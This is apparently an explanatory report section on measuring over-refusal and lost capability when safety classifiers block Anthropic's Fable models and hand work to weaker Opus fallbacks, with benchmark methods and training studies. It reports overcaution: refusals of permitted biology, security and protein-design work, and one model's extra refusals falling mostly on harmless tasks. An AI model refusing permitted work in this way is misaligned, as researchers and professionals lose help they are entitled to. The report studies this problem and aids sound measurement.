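Converting a per-request error rate into a per-session rate is complicated because errors aren't independent. In 1,000 sessions of 50 requests each, an error rate of 0.1% produces 50 false blocks. If the blocks are random, they affect about 49 sessions, but if they occur five to a session, they affect only 10. Such clustering is likely because Fable's classifiers also process earlier parts of the conversation. Anthropic warns that someone who switches back to Fable after a fallback may trigger another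 fallback if the original request is still in the conversation.

A count of blocks can also understate how much of Fable's help a user loses. After an automatic switch, Claude's apps keep using Opus for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. If the classifier blocks only the tenth request in a 50-request conversation, the block rate is 2%, but Opus may answer 41 of the requests.

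A single block can do more harm in automated work. In the test with MMLU questions, the blocks appeared as error messages, and the tester warned that one such error could stop a larger job shared by several AI agents. Weidener and colleagues make the same point about protein design, where software may run a long chain of steps and a refusal at any step ends the whole process.

### Recognising a refusal

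Classifier blocks are easy to count because Anthropic's API marks them. A refusal written by the model is ordinary text, so researchers need a way to recognise it.

The cheapest method is to search responses for set phrases, such as "I can't help with that". Jordan compared a phrase search with two judging models. The phrase search gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, against 20.9% from the judges, because the model often began with a refusal and then answered anyway. For Opus 5, the phrase search gave 7.0% and the judges 11.5%, because Opus tended to refuse more conversationally. GPT-5 mini therefore seemed to refuse nearly five times as often as Opus 5 when measured by phrase search, but less than twice as often when measured by the judges.

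Phrase searches work better when refusals are blunt. Weidener and colleagues found that a phrase search agreed with a panel of three judging models on 97.3% of 150 sampled prompts. The search missed four hedged refusals and labeled no answers as refusals.

A judging model can handle unusual wording, but its instructions still have to specify how to classify some difficult cases. Jordan told the judges to count an answer with warnings as compliance if it contained what the user had asked for. An offer to do a different task counted as a refusal. Telling a user that a question rested on a false belief counted as compliance, because the user had received correct information.

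Jordan used two judges from companies other than the one that made the model being tested, and counted a reply as a refusal only if both judges agreed. To check them, Jordan also labelled 100 replies by hand, most of them chosen because they were hard to judge. The judges agreed on 89 of these, and their verdict matched Jordan's label on 81 of the 89. In seven of the eight mismatches, the judges labelled the reply a refusal and Jordan labelled it an answer, so the published rates may be slightly too high. Jordan's labels could also be wrong, particularly because they came from one person who also designed the experiment.

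Counting partial answers as refusals can change the rate even more than the choice of judge. Weidener and colleagues wrote 47 sets of three protein-design prompts. Each set kept the task the same but changed the target, for example from a human protein to a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium and then to a bacterial toxin. Across 19 models, the refusal rate was 30.2% if only direct and indirect refusals counted, and 47.3% if everything short of full compliance counted. On the benign prompts alone, the two rates differed by 18 percentage points.

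*RefusalBench* defines the strict rate in two ways. The definition in the methods section combines direct refusals with empty or irrelevant replies, which gives 30.4%, while the one in the results section combines direct and indirect refusals. The two totals are almost equal here, but they could differ widely for a model that often avoids a question without openly refusing it.

Whether a measure includes partial refusals is especially important for models trained with safe completion. If a chemist asks for a figure that the policy allows and the model gives only a general explanation, a count of only outright refusals would leave this out, but a more careful count would include it as a partial over-refusal.

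### Combined scores

Developers and testers often combine both kinds of error into one number. The most common is F1, which ranges from 0 to 1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A high F1 requires both good precision and good recall, but the score doesn't reveal which error is more common. These two invented classifiers have the same F1 on a test set in which half the requests are harmful:

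| | Recall | False positive rate | F1, half harmful | F1, 7% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict classifier | 90% | 35% | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| Lenient classifier | 70% | 5% | 0.80 | 0.59 |

The strict classifier misses far fewer harmful requests but blocks seven times as many harmless ones. Someone choosing a filter for a cooking chatbot would probably want the lenient one, and someone trying to prevent a biological attack might want the strict one, but they couldn't tell the two apart by F1.

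F1 also depends on the share of requests that are harmful, because precision does. In the last column, where only 7% are harmful, both scores fall although neither classifier has changed. About 7% of the prompts in ToxicChat, a public test set of real chatbot requests, are toxic, while 44% of those in XSTest are unsafe. The same classifier can therefore get very different F1 scores on the two sets even if it makes each kind of error at the same rate on both.

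Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* ranks safety classifiers by their average F1 on XSTest, ToxicChat and WildGuardTest. It also reports recall and specificity separately, which is more useful to a buyer than the ranking. Specificity is the share of safe requests that a classifier allows, or 1 minus the false positive rate. Artificial Analysis partnered with NVIDIA, which makes several of the classifiers in the comparison, but says it did the analysis independently.

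Weidener and colleagues use a different combined score, Youden's J, which is recall minus the false positive rate. It doesn't depend on how common harmful requests are, and it can help identify a model that refuses indiscriminately. Grok 4.20 had the highest J of the 19 models, 0.787, although it ranked seventh in refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7's J was 65% lower than that of earlier versions, and it was no better at catching dual-use prompts, so its additional refusals were mostly of harmless work.

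But J doesn't show the balance between the two types of error. A classifier with 90% recall and a 30% false positive rate has the same J (0.60) as one with 62% recall and a 2% false positive rate. *RefusalBench* also counts every refusal of a dual-use prompt as correct when calculating J. This matches Fable's policy on biology, but it would lower the score of a developer that had decided to allow such research.

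### What a report of over-refusal should state

A developer that publishes an over-refusal rate should state:

- The policy and its date, and whether the rate includes blocks inside the safety margin.
- The model, classifiers, threshold and system prompt, and whether the test used an app or the programming interface.
- The source and number of the requests, and who decided that the policy allowed them.
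- How the testers recognised refusals, how they counted partial answers, and how often their labels were wrong.
- Whether the rate is per request, per session or per user, with separate figures for subjects such as biology and cybersecurity.
- The recall of the same system at the same threshold, including its recall on jailbreaks.

For example, a developer might report that its complete system refused or blocked 240 of 20,000 allowed requests, or 1.2%, and that 180 of these were inside the margin. It could then break the total down into 80 of 1,000 biology requests, 120 of 3,000 security requests and 40 of the remaining 16,000. From this breakdown, a biologist could expect a rate of 8%, and most other users 0.25%. The developer should also report the system's recall. Raising the threshold could eliminate all 180 blocks inside the margin, but only the recall would show how many more harmful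 requests got through.

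## How the loss of capability is measured

An over-refusal rate measures how often a system blocks allowed requests, but not how much the user loses each time. A biologist whose question goes to Opus instead of Fable loses almost nothing if Opus answers it equally well. To measure the loss, a tester has to compare what the model can do without its classifiers to what users receive when the classifiers are on.

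If a weaker model answers every blocked task, users receive

delivered score = (1 − *f*) × full score + *f* × fallback score

where *f* is the share of tasks that the classifiers block. Suppose the full model scores 80, the fallback model scores 60 and the classifiers block 5% of tasks. The delivered score is 0.95 × 80 + 0.05 × 60 = 79, so the average loss is one point.

That average can hide a much larger loss for some users. If the blocks are spread at random, everyone averages 79. If they are all in one field that makes up 5% of the work, people in that field get 60, the same as they would get from the weaker model, and everyone else still gets 80. Fable's blocks are concentrated like this, mostly in biology and cybersecurity.

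The formula also counts a blocked attack as lost capability. When Fable can't build an exploit, its score on a hacking test falls, as Anthropic intended. The lower score is a drawback only to the extent that people needed the blocked work for legitimate purposes.

### Fable with its safeguards on

Anthropic published enough figures in June to check the formula against results from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 coding tasks that a model carries out by typing commands. Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%. Fable 5's safeguards intervened in 20.9% of its trials, and Opus 4.8 took over for the rest of the task. The formula predicts 86.9% for Fable, but it scored 84.3%. That is 3.7 points below Mythos instead of the predicted 1.1, so Fable kept less than a third of Mythos's lead over Opus.

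Some of the difference may be chance, since Mythos and Opus made only 445 attempts each. The formula also uses each model's average over all tasks, but the true loss depends on how the models compare on the blocked tasks, which may have been unusual. Unusual tasks would explain the whole 3.7 points only if Mythos beat Opus by about 18 points on the blocked trials, compared with 5 points overall. Changing models mid-task may also have hurt performance, because Opus had to continue work that another model had planned.

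Users lost almost no capability where the classifiers rarely fired. On SWE-bench Pro, which tests models on fixing problems in real software projects, Mythos 5 scored 80.3% and Fable 5 scored 80%. Both scored 85.0% on a test of operating a computer's desktop.

In cybersecurity, users lost nearly all of the stronger model's advantage. ExploitBench tests how far a model can get towards exploiting known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Fable 5's classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. Anthropic called Fable 5.1's cyber performance "nearly identical" to that of Opus 4.8 for the same reason. Anthropic published no separate cyber scores for either Fable model, so the conclusion that users lost nearly all the advantage rests on how consistently the classifiers fired. In real use, Opus might benefit slightly from the work Fable did before the block.

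The size of the loss depends on the task. When Anthropic asked models to build exploits from known crashes in Firefox, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%, a gap of almost 80 points. Mythos 5.1, which Fable's users couldn't use, later reached 98.0%. Fable's cyber fallback was still Opus 4.8, so the measured loss grew to 89 points even though those users had lost nothing in the meantime.

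Fallback also affects how the system behaves. Anthropic ran about 720 simulated investigations in which an AI model tried to draw bad behaviour out of Fable 5.1, with the classifiers and fallback switched on. Behaviour became slightly worse on several measures because the fallback models were less aligned with Anthropic's intentions. The fallback models were also less able to help a malicious user. Anthropic says that at such low scores, its misuse measures mostly reflect a willingness to give slight help, not how dangerous the help would be. In a similar test in June that focused on misuse, Fable 5 seemed harder to misuse than Opus 4.8, even though more than half of its conversations fell back to Opus.

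### What independent testers can measure

Outsiders couldn't run the comparison because Anthropic hadn't released Mythos 5 to the public. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes the difficulty they faced with Fable 5. A score measured without the classifiers applies to a model that the public can't use, and one measured with them may become outdated because Anthropic can retune the system at any time.

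The system that redirects questions can change within days. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking "What is protein?" the day after Fable launched sent its author to a weaker model. By the time the article appeared, Fable was answering the question normally. Running the same benchmark on both dates could have given different results for the same model.

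Testers could also unknowingly credit Fable with another model's answers. Claude Code recorded a switch to Opus in a separate log, not in the answer itself, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had answered.

*Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes how four evaluators dealt with blocked items:

| Evaluator | Treatment of blocked items | Result for Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Counted Opus 4.8's answers as part of Fable's score | 64.9 on its Intelligence Index, the highest of any model |
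| Vals AI | Published one score with Opus's answers and one with every refusal as a failure | 93.18% and 55.56% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions |
| Agents' Last Exam | Separated the tasks Fable finished alone from those Opus took over | 22.8% alone, 17.6% with Opus |
| ARC Prize Foundation | Declined to run its verified tests | No score |

The ARC Prize Foundation objected to Anthropic's 30-day storage of all traffic because it would have exposed the foundation's private questions. As a result of this safeguard, users lost a measurement, even though the safeguard had not blocked any requests.

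Vals AI ranked Fable 5 second on GPQA Diamond when Opus answered the questions Fable refused, and 94th when it didn't. The scores differed by about 38 points, which is the share of all questions that Fable refused and Opus then answered correctly. Vals AI's overall index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92% without Opus, so a reader who saw only the index would have missed the much larger drop in science.

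Both GPQA scores are accurate, but for different users. A programmer who has set up a fallback can expect about 93%, close to the 94.1% that Anthropic reports for Mythos 5. Without a fallback, the programmer can expect about 56%, because the blocked questions go unanswered. Neither score measures how well Fable would have done on the blocked questions. GPQA is also too easy to show much difference between strong models, and Anthropic plans to stop using it.

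Agents' Last Exam scored the tasks Fable finished alone separately from those Opus took over, which is more informative but harder to interpret. Fable scored 22.8% on the tasks it finished alone, close to the 23.8% of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and well above the 15.8% of Opus 4.8. The lower score on the tasks Opus took over may partly reflect harder tasks, not just a weaker model. The published figures are also slightly inconsistent, probably because the refusal rate and the scores cover different sets of tasks. If Opus had taken over 35% of tasks, matching the reported refusal rate, the combined score would have been 21.0% rather than the reported 22.0%.

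Leaving blocked questions out of a benchmark would be worse, because only the safest-looking questions would remain, and the score would rise or fall depending on how hard those were.

Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that fallback models helped with 23 of 267 attempts at Terminal-Bench 2.1 tasks. Counting those 23 as failures lowers the score from 85.02% to 79.03%, or from 227 successes to 211. Therefore, 16 of the 23 attempts with fallback succeeded (70%), compared with 86% of the attempts without it. With only 23 attempts, the gap could be due to chance, but a lower success rate is what one would expect if blocks reduce the capability available to the user.

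Versions of Fable are harder to compare when evaluators change units. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded a fallback on about 8% of the tasks in its index for Fable 5, mostly science questions. For Fable 5.1, it instead reported that fallback models wrote about 4% of the output tokens. Blocks may have become rarer, but fallbacks on 8% of tasks could also produce 4% of the tokens if the fallback answers were shorter than average.

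### Whether refusal training weakens the model

A classifier leaves the model itself unchanged, but training a model to refuse does change it, and could make it worse at tasks that nobody wants to block. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines this "safety tax" as the fall in a model's reasoning performance caused by safety training:

safety tax = reasoning score before − reasoning score after

If the score stays the same or rises, the tax is zero.

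*Safety Tax* (2025) introduced the term "safety tax" for the loss of capability that safety training causes in models that reason at length before they answer. In its experiments, training a model to reason made it less safe. A second round of training, on safety examples, restored the safety but lowered accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks. Training on DirectRefusal, a dataset that teaches a model to refuse at once, made models safer than training on SafeChain, whose examples include reasoning, but lowered accuracy more. The paper concludes that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training.

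A later experiment casts doubt on that conclusion. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, noticed that reasoning models were much safer when the researchers switched off their reasoning. They used this to build a training method called PreSafe:

1. They recorded which requests a safe model refused, such as the same model with its reasoning off.
2. They trained a small classifier to predict those refusals.
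3. They trained the reasoning model so that its internal state predicted the classifier's verdict before any reasoning began. In the same training, it learned to refuse harmful requests and to reason through benign ones.
4. They discarded the classifier and kept only the retrained model.

The training data contained about 5,000 harmful requests and 3,000 benign ones. For one of the models, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the researchers compared PreSafe with SafeChain and with another safety method, R2D:

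| Training | Harmful requests refused | Benign requests refused | Reasoning on three benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 34.0% | 4.0% | Baseline |
| SafeChain | 45.2% | 9.6% | About the same |
| R2D | 83.7% | 38.2% | Worse on all three |
| PreSafe | 94.6% | 11.4% | About the same |

PreSafe made one model much safer with no clear loss of reasoning, so a large safety tax isn't inevitable. However, the model refused almost three times as many benign requests as before. On a small Qwen model, PreSafe instead reduced benign refusals from 16.8% to 10.4%. Testing reasoning alone would not have revealed either change in refusals.

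*Safety Tax* found that SafeChain significantly reduced reasoning accuracy, whereas Chen and colleagues found almost no loss on this model. The two teams trained different models under different conditions, so the loss probably depends on those details. Chen and colleagues could also have missed a small loss. They tested reasoning on only two of their six models, and one of their benchmarks, a 2024 mathematics competition, has just 30 problems, so each is worth more than three percentage points.

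Researchers have tried several other ways of avoiding the tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method that freezes the parts of a model most important for reasoning during safety training, and cites evidence that safety examples with shorter reasoning do less damage. *ThinkSafe* (2026) starts from the idea that examples written by a larger model may be too unlike what the model being trained would write. Its method steers that model towards refusing, collects the safety reasoning it produces and trains it on that reasoning. A very small Qwen model trained this way was safer than one trained with GRPO, which takes more compute, and reasoned about as well. This comparison between two safety methods doesn't show that either avoided the tax.

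*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together without assuming that improving one must reduce the other. This seems right, since the experiments with small open models gave conflicting results and may not apply to a much larger commercial model.

It is unknown how much capability, if any, Mythos 5 lost through training to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic's safety tests use "helpful-only" versions of its models, which lack this training. Anthropic said that it hadn't directly compared such a version with the final Mythos 5, though it expected their abilities in risky areas to be similar. Any such loss would affect both Mythos and Fable, so comparing the two models can't reveal it.

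### Cost and delay

Running the newer classifiers adds very little computation, but a fallback can still cost the user money. The Decoder reports that rerouted requests count towards the bill. In July, Artificial Analysis put the average cost of a task in its index at $2.75 for Fable 5 with fallback, compared with $1.80 for Opus 4.8. Someone whose work Fable always blocks is therefore better off using Opus directly. A block partway through an answer also delays the user, who has to wait for Opus after waiting for the text that the classifier stopped.

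### Who bears the loss

Biologists have documented their losses in most detail. LatchBio, which makes benchmarks for biological data analysis, found that Fable 5.1 refused all of LatchBio's long tasks and nearly all the tasks on its biosecurity and therapeutics benchmarks. The refusals clustered in subjects such as antimicrobial resistance and how viruses escape immunity, which matter both for developing treatments and for planning an attack. LatchBio's testers praised the answers Fable 5.1 did give. For example, its answer to a question about mutations in mitochondrial DNA used a fact about inheritance that was missing from Opus 5's answer.

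How much a user loses from a block depends on the fallback, which for Fable 5.1 is Opus 5 in biology and the older Opus 4.8 in cybersecurity. Anthropic tested the models on professional tasks, and the difference between Mythos 5.1 and the relevant fallback gives the loss when Fable blocks such a task:

| Task | Mythos 5.1 | Fallback model | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building exploits from Firefox crashes | 98.0% | 8.8% (Opus 4.8) | 89.2 |
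| Finding and fixing errors in laboratory protocols | 70.2% | 61.1% (Opus 5) | 9.1 |
| Designing protein sequences | 46.0% | 42.4% (Opus 5) | 3.6 |
| Organic chemistry | 69.2% | 65.7% (Opus 5) | 3.5 |
| Extending a published laboratory protocol | 77.2% | 80.0% (Opus 5) | −2.8 |
| Biological data problems that human experts couldn't solve | 44.1% | 51.8% (Opus 5) | −7.7 |

On the last two tasks, a biologist whose request was blocked would on average get a better answer from Opus 5 than from Fable 5. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement in August that Opus 5 lacks Fable 5's level of biological capability. Either biologists lose less from a block than that statement suggests, or these tests miss the advanced research in which the models differ most. Biologists benefit from Opus 5 only if the fallback is on. Without it, LatchBio's refused tasks would produce no answer.

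The loss to security professionals is much larger. A penetration tester with a client's permission needs working exploits, and Fable provides little more than Opus 4.8 does. Some of the blocked work has no obvious connection with attacks. In ProgramBench, a model must rebuild a program from its compiled file and documentation, as a company might need to do if it had lost an old system's source code. Anthropic reported no separate score for Fable 5, because the cyber classifiers block that kind of task. Mythos 5 scored between 84% and 93%, depending on the number of attempts, and Opus 4.8 between 79% and 88%, so the block causes a loss of about five points.

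### Compared with what?

Whether Fable's users gained or lost depends on what they would otherwise have had. Security professionals lost most of the value that Mythos would have given them. But Anthropic had refused in April to release an earlier Mythos model to the public, and the best Claude model available to everyone before Fable was Opus 4.8. If the real alternative was no release, users gained a great deal. Anthropic's public models went from 69.2% to 80% on SWE-bench Pro, and from 34.3% to 46.3% on the main part of FrontierCode, a harder programming test. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* reports a rise of roughly five points on its index. Blocked users gained nothing from Fable, but they could still use Opus 4.8.

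The comparison with Mythos has a weakness, since an unrestricted release would also have given Mythos's abilities to attackers. Looser safeguards at other companies don't show that such a release would have been safe, since Mythos 5 reached an average of 10.75 of the 16 goals on ExploitBench in June, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 4.44.

The comparison with no release is too generous to Anthropic, because the company decides what it would otherwise have done. Any restricted release looks like a gain for users if the developer says it would otherwise have released nothing. Anthropic could also have released Fable some weeks or months later with fewer mistaken blocks. Compared with that option, users gained only the extra weeks of access, and the US government's suspension took away almost three of those weeks.

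The gain over other public models also shrank quickly. Anthropic had released Opus 5 by 24 July, when Fable 5 had been available for less than four weeks in total. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 scored 70% on the programming test CursorBench at $8.23 a task, while Fable 5 scored 70.5% at $17.32. Opus 5 was clearly ahead in Artificial Analysis' tests of professional work. Fable 5.1 regained the lead in September, scoring 66 on the Intelligence Index against 63 for Opus 5.

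Once Opus 5 was available, a security professional whose request was blocked on Fable could be worse off than if they hadn't used Fable at all. Fable 5.1 still sent blocked cyber requests to Opus 4.8, which built exploits in 8.8% of the Firefox trials, compared with 52.4% for Opus 5. Anthropic recommended Opus 5, with verified access, for security work that Fable blocked.

Each baseline suits a different decision. Comparing Fable with what users would have had without it helps decide whether to launch in June, and this comparison favours the launch. Comparing Fable with Mythos on work that the policy allows helps decide how much to spend on a more precise classifier, because users would get Mythos's performance on that work if the classifier stopped making mistakes. Using Opus 4.8 as the baseline for this second decision would make even a badly imprecise classifier look harmless.
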